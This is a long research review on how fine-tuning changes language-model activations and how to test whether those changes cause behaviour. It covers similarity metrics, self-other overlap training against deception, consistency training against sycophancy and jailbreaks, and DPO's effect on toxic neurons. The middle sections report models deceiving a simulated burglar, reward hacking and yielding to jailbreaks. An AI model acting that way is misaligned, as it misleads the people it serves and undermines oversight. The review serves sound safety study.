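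The correlations could also have a common cause. Heavier training moves the activations further and disturbs behavior more, which would produce a correlation even if the measured distance had no effect on behavior. Checking whether the refusal distance predicts refusals better than the sycophancy distance does would be a simple test of this. The refusal distance may also partly measure the refusal the model is about to produce, because it is taken at the last input token.

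Distance and behavior also did not always change together during training. With supervised fine-tuning, some behaviors, including sycophancy, worsened early and then partly recovered, even though the activations kept moving further from those of the original model.

### MENTIS and the attempt to measure alignment by geometry

Saha, Raina and colleagues (2026), in *MENTIS*, propose a more specialized measure of what preference training, such as DPO, changes inside a model. Their idea is to measure how activations turn from one layer to the next, which they call torsion. They take the centered activations of a prompt's T tokens at one layer, C, and at the next layer, C′, and compute

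M = CᵀC′ / T and S = (M − Mᵀ) / 2

If the next layer only multiplied every activation by the same number, M would equal its own transpose and S would be zero. The size of S, ‖S‖_F, therefore measures something like rotation. MENTIS compares ‖S‖_F between an instruction-tuned model and the same model after preference training.

They tested four pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Torsion changed by different amounts for different concepts, such as justice, peace and war. As a fraction of the average, its variation across concepts was 0.64, compared with 0.08 for CKA. Torsion also separated safe from unsafe prompts with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.64 for cosine distance. Safe prompts changed more than unsafe ones in all four pairs, which suggests that preference training did more than add a reaction to dangerous requests.

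But greater variation doesn't make a measure more accurate, since noise varies too. MENTIS would need a test like the one Ding and colleagues proposed, using models that differ in a known way. The changes were also only 0.002 to 0.008, against a baseline of about 0.98. Comparing a model with itself gave differences below 0.0001, so numerical error doesn't explain the changes, but ordinary further training could. MENTIS also needs a control run on harmless data to test for that.

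Saha and colleagues describe MENTIS as a diagnostic that shows correlation, not causation. They suggest starting interventions at the layer with the largest change. That layer was fairly consistent across prompts in three of the pairs, but for Llama-3.1-8B its index averaged 20.3 with a standard deviation of 13.4, a spread too wide to narrow the search much in a 32-layer model.

### Similarity scores as detectors of change

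Tonmoy (2026), in *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, argues that similarity scores can detect change but can't predict its effect on what a model does. The study altered E5, a model that turns text into vectors for search engines, in several ways. Contrastive training, which teaches the model to match questions with relevant passages, suits this purpose. Training it to fill in missing words does not. The last two columns show the change in search quality, in percentage points:

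| Change to E5 | CKA with the original | Web search | Medical search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive training, small set of added weights | 0.884 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Random noise in the weights | 0.880 | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| Contrastive training, all weights | 0.854 | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Filling in missing words | 0.807 | −10.2 | −12.7 |

The medical results in the middle rows are more convincing evidence against CKA than the large loss in the last row, which Tonmoy emphasizes. The medical model with all its weights retrained had moved further from the original than the noisy one, but lost much less. The model in the last row had drifted furthest of all, so a defender of CKA could say that its score correctly indicated a problem.

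A model's representations can also change substantially as its performance improves. Training BERT to fill in missing words preserved 84% of each text's nearest neighbors and raised medical search quality by 1.2 points, while contrastive training preserved only 32% and raised it by 16 points.

Layer-by-layer similarity scores don't reliably locate the mechanism either. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models on six datasets. They estimated which components each task depended on and checked the estimates with activation patching. The layers that contained most of these components were generally not the ones that had changed most. The changed layers may still have contributed to the improvement, because a task can depend heavily on components that already worked before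 training. But a team that looks for the mechanism only where similarity is lowest may miss it.

Even so, detecting change is useful. The scores are cheap, need no labels, and can reveal a change that nobody thought to write a test for. They can also count against a claim. If a team says that its training affected only how the model handles medical evidence, a large drop in similarity on cooking questions is a reason for doubt. The conclusions that a score permits depend on what the team compares it with:

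| Result | What a team can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| High similarity | The patterns with the most variance survived on these prompts | Whether a smaller feature that decides the answers changed |
| Low similarity | Those patterns changed | Whether the change affects the behavior, and whether it helps or harms |
| A larger drop than after equally long training on unrelated data | The drop probably reflects this training's content, not just its length | Whether the change caused the new behavior |

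Identical raw activations before and after fine-tuning support a stronger conclusion than similarity scores alone. If a layer's activations on a set of prompts match at every token position, the later layers receive the same input, so any difference in the model's answers to those prompts must come from changes to the later layers' weights.

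## What if the geometry was itself the training target?

The studies described so far mostly trained models on their answers and examined the activations afterwards. Other methods train the activations directly, using a distance between two sets of activations as the loss. If that distance shrinks during training, this shows that the optimizer worked, but it is weak evidence for the theory behind the choice of distance.

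Suppose the theory is that a model deceives less when it represents two kinds of prompt more similarly. A team trains a model only on honest answers and finds that the two representations have moved closer together. Using invented numbers, the probability of this result might be 0.6 if the theory is right and 0.2 if it is wrong, a likelihood ratio of 3. If the team instead includes the distance between the representations in the loss, the probability is close to 1 either way, so the ratio is also close to 1 and the result barely supports the theory. It would be more informative if the distance stayed the same but deception still fell, because something else must then have reduced the deception.

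Training on a distance is also an intervention, so if the behavior changes, something the training did must have caused it. But an optimizer can shrink a distance in many ways, such as merging two concepts, making all the activations smaller, or weakening the effect of the words that differ between the prompts. Each of these could affect the answers differently, and the loss doesn't indicate which one occurred. Better evidence comes from things the loss doesn't measure, such as untrained layers, unfamiliar prompts, and behavior that the theory predicts but rival theories don't. Similarly, once training has penalized the score of a safety monitor that reads activations, a low score is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

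### Self-other overlap fine-tuning

*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) took its training target from research on human empathy. The paper cites studies in which people who had performed extreme acts of altruism showed more overlap between how their brains represented themselves and others. People with psychopathic traits showed less overlap in response to pain, and are more likely to deceive. Carauleanu and colleagues reasoned that a language model might also deceive less if it represented itself and others more similarly.

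In the main test, the model is in a house with a burglar named Bob. One room holds a cheap object and another holds an expensive one, and only the model knows which object is in which room. The model and Bob both want to steal the expensive object, and Bob asks where it is. Recommending the room with the cheap object counts as deception.

The fine-tuning used pairs of prompts that differ only in who is stealing. In one, "you" plan to steal an item and have to suggest a room to "yourself". In the other, "Bob" replaces both words. The loss is the mean squared difference

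L = (1/d) Σᵢ (aᵢ(you) − aᵢ(Bob))²

where a(you) and a(Bob) are the outputs of one layer's attention on the two prompts, and d is how many numbers each contains. Carauleanu and colleagues trained each model with five random seeds and tested it on objects and rooms that it had not seen in training. They also tried two less similar scenarios. In Treasure Hunt, the model and Bob compete to find a valuable object, and in Escape Room, the model needs a key hidden in one of two rooms. The table gives each figure before and after training:

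| Model | Average distance in MLP layers | Deception: burglar | Deception: Treasure Hunt | Deception: Escape Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.107 → 0.078 | 73.6% → 17.3% | 100% → 99.7% | 98.8% → 59.2% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.527 → 0.527 | 100% → 9.4% | 100% → 0% | 98.8% → 6.6% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 0.593 → 0.315 | 100% → 2.7% | 99.6% → 0% | 100% → 0.5% |

The loss contains no answers, so these large falls in deception were not guaranteed. Asking the untrained models to be honest with Bob had almost no effect. On MT-Bench, a general test of chat ability scored out of 10, Gemma and CalmeRys lost less than half a point and Mistral's score barely changed. The workshop version of the paper reports that Mistral's deception rate fell from 95.2% to 15.9%, so the starting rate may depend on details of the test.

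### Did the overlap reduce the deception?

If greater overlap made the models more honest, deception should fall where overlap rises. In Gemma, the average distance across the MLP layers didn't change, yet deception almost disappeared in all three scenarios. In Mistral, the distance fell by about a quarter, but the model still deceived Bob in nearly every Treasure Hunt.

Carauleanu and colleagues found no change in the distance over Gemma's MLP layers, so they averaged it over the attention layers instead. That average fell from 11 to 7.67, but it includes layer 20, whose attention output was the training target, so training directly caused some of the fall. Choosing the measure after the first one showed no change also makes it weaker evidence than a measure chosen in advance.

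The distance was measured on prompts like those used in training, so Mistral's overlap may never have risen on Treasure Hunt prompts, which could explain its result. Measuring the distance on those prompts would test the theory, which predicts that it fell in Gemma and CalmeRys but not in Mistral.

Even in Mistral and CalmeRys, the smaller distances don't necessarily mean that the models represent themselves and Bob more similarly, because the mean squared difference also depends on the size of the activations. Multiplying every activation by 0.85 would multiply the mean squared difference by 0.72, taking Mistral's from 0.107 to about 0.077, roughly where it ended up. Dividing by the typical distance between unrelated prompts would remove this effect of activation size.

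### Answering Bob's question as its own

A simpler explanation for the results is that the models learned to answer Bob's question as they would answer it for themselves. A would-be thief choosing a room for itself would pick the one with the object it wants. Training brings the activations for "Bob" closer to those for "you", which may lead the model to give Bob the same answer. In the burglar scenario, that answer is also the honest one. Carauleanu and colleagues tested seven variants that changed Bob's name, the description of the goals, or the wording of the question. But the two answers are the same in all seven, so these tests can't show whether a model is being honest or giving the answer it would choose for itself.

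A scenario with three rooms could distinguish three ways a model might answer. Suppose the model wants a diamond in the bedroom, Bob wants a letter in the study, and the attic is empty. Bob asks where the letter is, but the model wants to keep him from finding it. An honest model would name the study, a model that answers as it would for itself would name the bedroom, and a deceptive one would probably name the attic.

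Carauleanu and colleagues also tested whether their training erased useful distinctions between self and other. In their Perspectives test, the model and Bob have seen the same object in different places, and the model must say where Bob thinks it is. Accuracy stayed at 100% for Mistral and Gemma and fell to 95.2% for CalmeRys. They conclude that the models have not fully merged their identity with Bob's. This is reassuring, but it doesn't favor the empathy theory over the simpler explanation, because a model could copy its own answer when recommending a room and still keep track of what Bob believes.

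Their simulation of two moving agents provides better evidence for the theory, because it measured overlap in agents that had not been trained to increase overlap. One agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, and a second agent follows the first. Carauleanu and colleagues trained some of the knowledgeable agents with an ordinary reward and others with a reward for luring the follower to the wrong landmark. The honest agents had higher overlap, and with at least 500 episodes per seed, average overlap identified the deceptive agents every time.

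"Overlap" here means the agent's activations are similar whether or not the follower is in view. An honest agent heads straight for the goal and can ignore the follower, while a deceptive one has to react to it. The measure may therefore detect attention to the follower rather than deception. Testing an agent rewarded for guiding a lost companion would help separate these explanations. That agent would also have to react to its companion, so it might show low overlap without deceiving anyone.

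Carauleanu and colleagues then trained a deceptive agent to have more overlap between its representations of self and other, while still rewarding it for deception. It ended up behaving much like an honest agent, which suggests that the overlap loss can outweigh the reward while both apply. If training continued without the overlap loss, a reward that depends on telling self from other could push the two representations apart again.

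### Consistency training on outputs and activations

Consistency training also uses pairs of prompts, but they differ in a cue that the model should ignore. A *clean* prompt might ask a multiple-choice question, and its *wrapped* version adds that the user likes a particular wrong answer. For jailbreaks, the wrapped version might hide a harmful request inside a role-play. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two forms of this training.

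Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on outputs. The model answers the clean prompt, and supervised fine-tuning then raises the probability of that answer on the wrapped prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT) works on geometry and minimizes the average of

‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

over all layers, where h is the activation of the model in training and h₀ is the fixed activation of the original model. The average covers only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, because training on every position proved unstable.

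Before training with ACT, Irpan and colleagues used activation patching to check whether matching the activations could reduce sycophancy. They ran Gemma 2 2B on wrapped prompts but replaced its activations with those from the clean prompts, at every layer and every token of the prompt. The model avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without patching. With only layer 20 patched, it avoided sycophancy 65% of the time.

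This supports the choice of target, though replacing every activation in the prompt comes close to deleting the user's opinion. The replacement also simulates an ACT loss of zero, which real training may not reach. After ACT, the same model avoided sycophancy 64.0% of the time, about two-fifths of the way from 49% to 86%.

The two methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts but differed greatly on jailbreaks:

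| Model | Sycophancy avoided: before | After ACT | After BCT | Jailbreaks that succeed: before | After ACT | After BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
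| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |

BCT did better than ACT on jailbreaks, but it also led Gemini to answer fewer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On one set of these requests, Gemini answered 98.1% before training, 95.2% after ACT and 73.1% after BCT.

Irpan and colleagues expected ACT to be either too hard to train or much more effective than BCT, because it constrains the model's computation more directly. They write that this expectation was wrong.

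### What does the model become consistent with?

ACT and BCT both use the model's own behavior on clean prompts as the target, so they help only if that behavior is good. Irpan and colleagues ensured this for jailbreaks by keeping only the requests that the model refused without the jailbreak. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) instead started from models they had trained to misbehave.

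ACT reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is graded, by 55.2 percentage points, and BCT reduced it by 48.5. Both methods also reduced emergent misalignment, broad misbehavior that results from training on narrow harmful data, by about 17 points. But sycophancy rose by 18.8 points after ACT and 10.0 after BCT. The increase was more consistent after ACT, where sycophancy fell in only 10% of runs, compared with 35% after BCT.

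Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their results and those of Irpan and colleagues to their sycophantic starting models, which often misbehaved even on clean prompts, so training reinforced the misbehavior. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because their example of a clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and contains no user opinion for the model to agree with. Whatever the cause, training with the same ACT loss reduced one kind of misbehavior and increased another, so a lower loss alone can't show that a model has become safer.

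Training a model to be consistent in one situation can also make it worse in another. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, used BCT to keep Gemma 3 27B calm when users repeatedly rejected its answers. Its frustration score fell from 4.50 to 0.54, but the jailbreak success rate rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

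Even if the starting model is well behaved, it can satisfy a consistency loss by ignoring the user's opinion altogether. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four consistency methods, including ACT and BCT. They then added hints to questions that the models answered wrongly unaided. Each hint named either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint more than half the time. Training reduced both rates by about the same amount.

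This resembles the model in the first section that ignores every stated opinion. But the test is demanding, because the hints came with no reasons, and a model that doesn't know the answer has little basis for telling a good hint from a bad one.

The improvement also depended on where the hint appeared. Every training hint came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved the hints to the end of the prompt, ACT removed less than a tenth of the harmful hint-following. This may be because ACT mainly changes how the hint affects the question's tokens, and a hint that comes after the question can't affect those tokens.

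Some of BCT's effect may not come from consistency. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on its own answers, with no hints in the prompts. This reduced how often Gemma followed the trained type of hint, and the reduction was two-thirds as large as BCT's. The same control made Llama follow hints more often.

### Do ACT and BCT learn different solutions?

Irpan and colleagues tracked the ACT and BCT losses while training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy. Training with ACT brought the activations closer together but barely reduced the BCT loss. Training with BCT reduced the BCT loss, while the activations moved further apart. They take this as evidence that the two methods learn different internal solutions.

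BCT, which did not optimize activation distance, reduced sycophancy about as much as ACT even though that distance rose, so a smaller distance isn't necessary for the improvement. But the distance is measured from the original model's activations, and almost any fine-tuning would move the model away from those. Comparing the BCT model's own activations on clean and wrapped prompts would show whether it treats them less alike.

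Gautam and colleagues compared the directions in which training methods shifted the model's activations, to see whether the methods had found different solutions. They calculated the average shift from the original Gemma 3 4B to each trained version, at the last token of 300 prompts. ACT and two other methods that match internal activity produced similar shifts. BCT's shift was unrelated to theirs in the attention and MLP outputs, and pointed partly the opposite way in deeper layers. An ordinary fine-tuning run lacked the pattern that the three internal methods shared, so not all further training produces it.

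Gautam and colleagues also patched one mid-layer activation from a model trained with an internal method into the original model. This recovered 78% of the accuracy gain, but only on prompts where the trained model was right and the original had followed the user's wrong suggestion, so the figure doesn't show how often such a patch would make a correct answer wrong. They acknowledge that they have not established a complete causal mechanism.

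Gupta and colleagues found more in common between the methods. They reset a small group of attention heads (separate units within a layer's attention), already known to carry hints to the answer, to their values on prompts without a hint. This corrected 60% to 91% of the hint-induced errors that remained after training, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. None of the methods had therefore removed this route from hint to answer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that all the methods weaken the route's effect, which could be true even if ACT and BCT shift the activations in different directions.

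To find where the improvement came from, they copied blocks of trained attention layers into the original model. For ACT on both models and BCT on Gemma, most of the improvement came from layers before these heads. For BCT on Llama, layers after the heads reproduced about a quarter of the improvement, compared with at most 8% for ACT. This suggests the two methods may differ more in Llama, although the Llama experiment used only one random seed.

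## How can one test whether the changed geometry caused the changed behavior?

A team can test a proposed change in geometry much as Gupta and colleagues tested blocks of attention layers. The team copies only that change from the tuned model into the original and checks whether the new behavior appears, then undoes the change in the tuned model and checks whether the behavior disappears. It also makes random changes of equal size for comparison, because a large enough disturbance will alter a model's answers regardless of what it represents.

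### Transfer, undo and compare

Suppose a team thinks that training reduced sycophancy by moving the activations at one layer along a direction v, which has length 1. The team runs the same prompt through both models and records the activation at that layer, h₀ in the original and h₁ in the tuned model. To transfer the change, it replaces the original model's activation with

h₀ + (v · h₁ − v · h₀) v

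and lets the remaining layers run. Everything at right angles to v stays as the original model computed it. To undo the change, the team swaps h₀ and h₁ in the formula and patches the tuned model instead.

The transfer tests whether the change is *sufficient* for the new behavior. The *fraction explained* expresses the result as a share of what fine-tuning achieved:

fraction explained = (original − patched) / (original − tuned)

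Each term is a score for the unwanted behavior. If the original model gives in to 60% of mistaken users, the tuned model to 20% and the patched model to 50%, the transfer accounts for 10/40, or a quarter, of the effect. The fraction can be below 0 or above 1, and it is unreliable when fine-tuning had little effect, because the denominator is then close to zero.

Undoing the change tests whether it is *necessary*. The two tests can disagree, and the disagreement is informative:

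| Transfer into the original model | Undo in the tuned model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The behavior appears | The behavior disappears | The change causes the behavior on these prompts |
| The behavior appears | The behavior remains | The change is enough on its own, but the tuned model has another route to the same behavior |
| The behavior does not appear | The behavior disappears | The change is needed, but works only together with other changes |
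| The behavior does not appear | The behavior remains | The change is a side effect, or the team intervened in the wrong place |

Scaling the whole weight change, as Jain and colleagues did, can't separate these cases because it affects everything that training altered. The random comparison moves each activation by the same distance, |v · h₁ − v · h₀|, along a random direction.

### Removing a concept from BERT

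An early form of the necessity test came from research on probes, whose accuracy doesn't show whether a model uses the information they detect. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted information from the vectors that BERT uses to predict words, then measured how many words it still got right. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the directions the probe used, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no new probe did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

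| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct before | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Type of name, such as a person or place | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

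Removing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by about 28 points more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that BERT uses this information. Removing information about grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 87 points, but removing the same number of random directions lowered it by 82. Both losses are large because BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 directions leaves almost nothing to predict words from.

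The phrase result clearly shows that a model can contain information it doesn't use at that point. A probe could find where phrases start 85% of the time, against 59% for guessing, yet BERT predicted words slightly better without the information. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier layer may already have used it. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance to BERT's predictions, though six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

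Deleting one property from a model's representations can also delete others correlated with it. Amnesic Probing checked for this by giving BERT the correct labels back and retraining its output layer. Word-prediction accuracy recovered fully after part of speech was deleted, to 97.3%, but only to 73.8% after grammatical relations were deleted, so the second deletion had also removed other information.

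A fine-tuning team could run this test on both the original model and the tuned one. If training taught the model to use a concept, deleting that concept should hurt the tuned model's new behavior and affect the original much less.

### Did DPO work by quieting a few toxic neurons?

The best-documented use of the transfer test concerns toxic language. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO made GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model, less abusive. They focused on the neurons in its MLP layers. Each neuron i has a key vector kᵢ, which determines how active it is, and a value vector vᵢ, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to that activity:

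MLP(x) = Σ mᵢ vᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

Here x is the layer's input and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognize toxic comments and found neurons whose value vectors pointed in the probe's direction. Many of these neurons made swear words and insults more likely.

On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, DPO lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights hardly changed, and the toxic neurons' vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to their values before DPO. But those neurons had become less active, and the residual stream had shifted consistently in one direction, out of the region that activates them. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO leaves the toxic neurons in place and learns a small offset, spread over many layers, that bypasses them.

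One experiment multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten in a model tuned with DPO. Toxicity rose to 0.458, almost exactly its level before tuning. But DPO had barely changed those key vectors, so restoring their original values would have done almost nothing, and a tenfold increase goes far beyond reversing the training. The result is good evidence that the tuned model can still produce toxic text through these neurons, but it doesn't show that reducing their activation made the model less toxic.

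If it was, then giving the original model the toxic neurons' new, lower activity should reproduce most of the improvement. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tried this in four models. They took the 256 neurons in each model whose value vectors aligned best with a toxicity probe and set each one to its average activity after DPO. In GPT-2, the toxicity score was 0.545 originally, 0.210 after DPO and 0.465 after patching, so

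fraction explained = (0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210) = 0.080 / 0.335 ≈ 24%

The scores differ from those of Lee and colleagues because the two studies used different toxicity classifiers. In the larger models, the toxic neurons explained even less. The last two columns describe a second experiment that patched far more neurons:

| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Fraction explained | Four groups patched | Fraction explained |
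|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% | 0.139 | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% | 0.278 | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2% | 0.260 | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% | 0.138 | 117% |

Averaging alone can't explain the low figures. Setting a neuron to a single average erases how its activity varied from prompt to prompt, and that variation might matter, but the second experiment used the same averages and recovered most or all of DPO's effect.

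### The four groups, and why 121% is not a better result than 100%

For the second experiment, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron pushed the residual stream in the toxic direction before and after DPO. Neurons in these models can have slightly negative activity, in which case they add their value vector in reverse. The neurons whose push toward toxicity had fallen therefore divide into four groups:

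| Value vector points | Activity before DPO | Effect before DPO | Change during DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward toxicity | Positive | Added toxicity | Activity fell, so the neuron added less |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Added toxicity | Activity rose, so the neuron added less |
| Toward toxicity | Negative | Reduced toxicity | Activity fell further, so the neuron reduced it more |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Reduced toxicity | Activity rose further, so the neuron reduced it more |

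Lee and colleagues' account covered only the neurons in the first row. Patching all four groups came close to DPO's effect in Llama and Gemma and exceeded it in GPT-2 and Mistral. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO works through many small shifts across the whole network.

This account is better supported than the one it replaces, but the match is less impressive than it looks. Every value vector points either toward toxicity or away from it, and every neuron's activity is either positive or negative, so the four groups together are all the neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell. These make up 52% to 58% of the MLP neurons in each model. Patching them transfers every change in those layers that reduced toxicity and none that increased it.

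That selection probably explains the overshoot. DPO also increased the toxic contribution of the other 42% to 48% of neurons. When Yang and colleagues transferred only those changes, toxicity rose in all four models, reaching 0.853 in GPT-2. Part of GPT-2's rise may come from damage to the model, since its log perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, went from 3.08 to 6.05. But in Gemma and Mistral, toxicity rose to 0.686 and 0.611 while perplexity hardly changed.

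A fraction of 121% therefore means that the patched GPT-2 is a different model from the one DPO produced, and a less toxic one. Sufficiency alone doesn't identify DPO's mechanism, as another result from the same study shows. Yang and colleagues built an edit that used no activations from the tuned model. It changed the activity of 55% of neurons by about 1% each, reducing it in neurons that point toward toxicity and increasing it in those that point away. In Llama, this brought the toxicity score to 0.241, the same as after DPO. The formula would give this edit a fraction explained of 100%, even though it transferred nothing from DPO.

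The edit's settings were chosen to compete with DPO, which explains the match, but a researcher looking for a mechanism can just as easily tune a candidate until it matches. Matching is harder on measures that nobody tuned for. DPO raised Llama's log perplexity from 1.94 to 2.69, while the edit left it at 1.96, which suggests that the two work differently.

Adding up the share of an effect that each component explains also doesn't give the share they explain together. In Mistral, patching the 256 toxic neurons explained 16% of DPO's effect, but patching the whole first group, about 71,000 neurons, explained under 2%. Adding the second group raised the share explained to 63%. A team that tests components one at a time could therefore miss an effect that they produce together.

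Yang and colleagues patched activity only from the tuned model into the original. Patching the four groups' original activity back into the tuned model would show whether DPO's improvement depends on them.

### Features that line up with a probe, and features that matter

Both toxicity studies chose neurons by how closely they aligned with a probe. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether this is a good way to find the parts of a model that affect its behavior. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively, then asked it to judge factual statements as true or false. Removing a known truth direction at layer 20 changed 18.1% of the answers, so the direction passed a necessity test.

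They then used a sparse autoencoder to divide the activations into 16,384 features and removed 16 at a time:

| Features removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The 16 most closely aligned with the truth direction | 6.8% |
| 16 that ranked high both for alignment and for estimated influence on the answer | 12.1% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

Removing the most closely aligned features had about half the effect of removing the second set, even though it removed more of the activation's length (13.9%, compared with 5.7%) and changed the probe's reading more. So even when a direction affects behavior, it may not do so through the features nearest to it.

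The probe was still useful. Selecting features by both their alignment and how strongly they were active changed 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction. The figure for the most aligned features was therefore low because they were selected by geometry alone, at least in this model and layer.

It is less clear what the direction represents. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the second set changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues interpret this as the loss of evidence that a statement is true, but removing a feature that simply favored the word "True" would have much the same effect.

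### Steering along a direction that a probe can read

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested steering on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released copies saved during pretraining. The study used six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages of training, on tasks with a designated right answer. A probe predicted the relevant variable with an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every size and stage.

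In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage, steering along the probe's direction had no clear effect on the model's preference for the right answer, compared with steering along random directions of the same length. In four of the other five, it pushed the model away from the right answer. About two of the 48 would have fallen outside Xun's no-effect range by chance, so no single exception should carry much weight.

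The result is a good reason not to assume that a readable direction will steer a model, but it has two weaknesses. First, the largest effect anywhere was 0.016, while random directions typically shifted the score by about 0.03 in the two biggest models, so a real effect of 0.016 would have gone unnoticed in those two. Second, the probe succeeded after only 1,000 training steps, when the models could do very little, which suggests that it was detecting a simple feature of the prompts. Steering along a direction for such a feature would be unlikely to change the answer anyway.

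### Matching the behavior without matching the geometry

A transfer can also reproduce a behavior without reproducing the geometry that supposedly explains it. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, studied this with changes of prompt instead of fine-tuning. They gave models the same stories or images after two different instructions, such as asking for a story's topic or asking for its emotion. They then fitted maps from the activations under the first instruction to those under the second, starting with simple maps and allowing more flexibility each time:

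1. Add the same vector to every activation.
2. Also rotate all the activations together and scale them by one number.
3. Also stretch each axis by a different amount.
4. Apply any affine map, which can mix the axes freely.
5. Apply a small neural network.

To test a map, they ran the model on new stories with the first instruction, replaced the last token's activation at one layer with its mapped version, and let it continue. They checked whether the model's answers suited the second instruction and whether its representations of the stories were now arranged by, for example, emotion.

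The first two maps preserve the relative distances between stories, so they can't create new clusters, but they still made the answers more like those under the second instruction. The affine map was the first to come close to the right arrangement, and it improved the answers further. New clusters may therefore contribute to a change in behavior without being needed for all of it.

Researchers could test whether the changed geometry matters by adding one constant vector to the original model's activations on a set of prompts. If that reproduces 90% of the fine-tuned model's new behavior, the clusters that appeared during training can explain little of that behavior on those prompts.

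### How an intervention can mislead

**Unnatural activations.** A patched activation combines parts from two runs, and the model might never produce that combination itself. Later layers may respond to it in ways that reveal little about how the model normally works. The damaged GPT-2 with a toxicity of 0.853 is an example. A team should check that patched activations have ordinary lengths and that the model still writes normally. Tiwari and colleagues, for example, confirmed that every answer was still a valid "True" or "False".

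**Dormant pathways.** Patching can also open a route that the model never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how with a network of three hidden units. It takes in a number x, sets its hidden units to (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit) = x

Only the third unit affects the output. The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output, but it is dormant because it is always 0.

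A researcher now runs the network on 1 and patches in a direction from a run on 5. The direction is (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mix of the two useless units. The hidden units are (1, 0, 1) in the first run and (5, 0, 5) in the second, so their positions along the direction differ by 4/√2. Adding that difference along the direction gives

(1, 0, 1) + (4/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (3, 2, 1)

and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has worked perfectly, as if the direction stored the input. In fact, the disconnected unit supplied the difference between the two runs, and the patch moved it into the dormant unit. Patching both units in full would give (5, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1.

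Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Tom met for lunch, and Tom handed the menu to", where the answer is the name that appears once. They searched one MLP layer for a direction that conveys the order of the names. Patching it between sentences with opposite orders reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the entire layer slightly strengthened the preference. They also found a direction with a larger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

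A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model usually favored the wrong name. The reduction was 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads ignore, and 123.6% when patching the whole residual stream. The three figures are similar because all earlier layers' contributions at that token must pass through this point.

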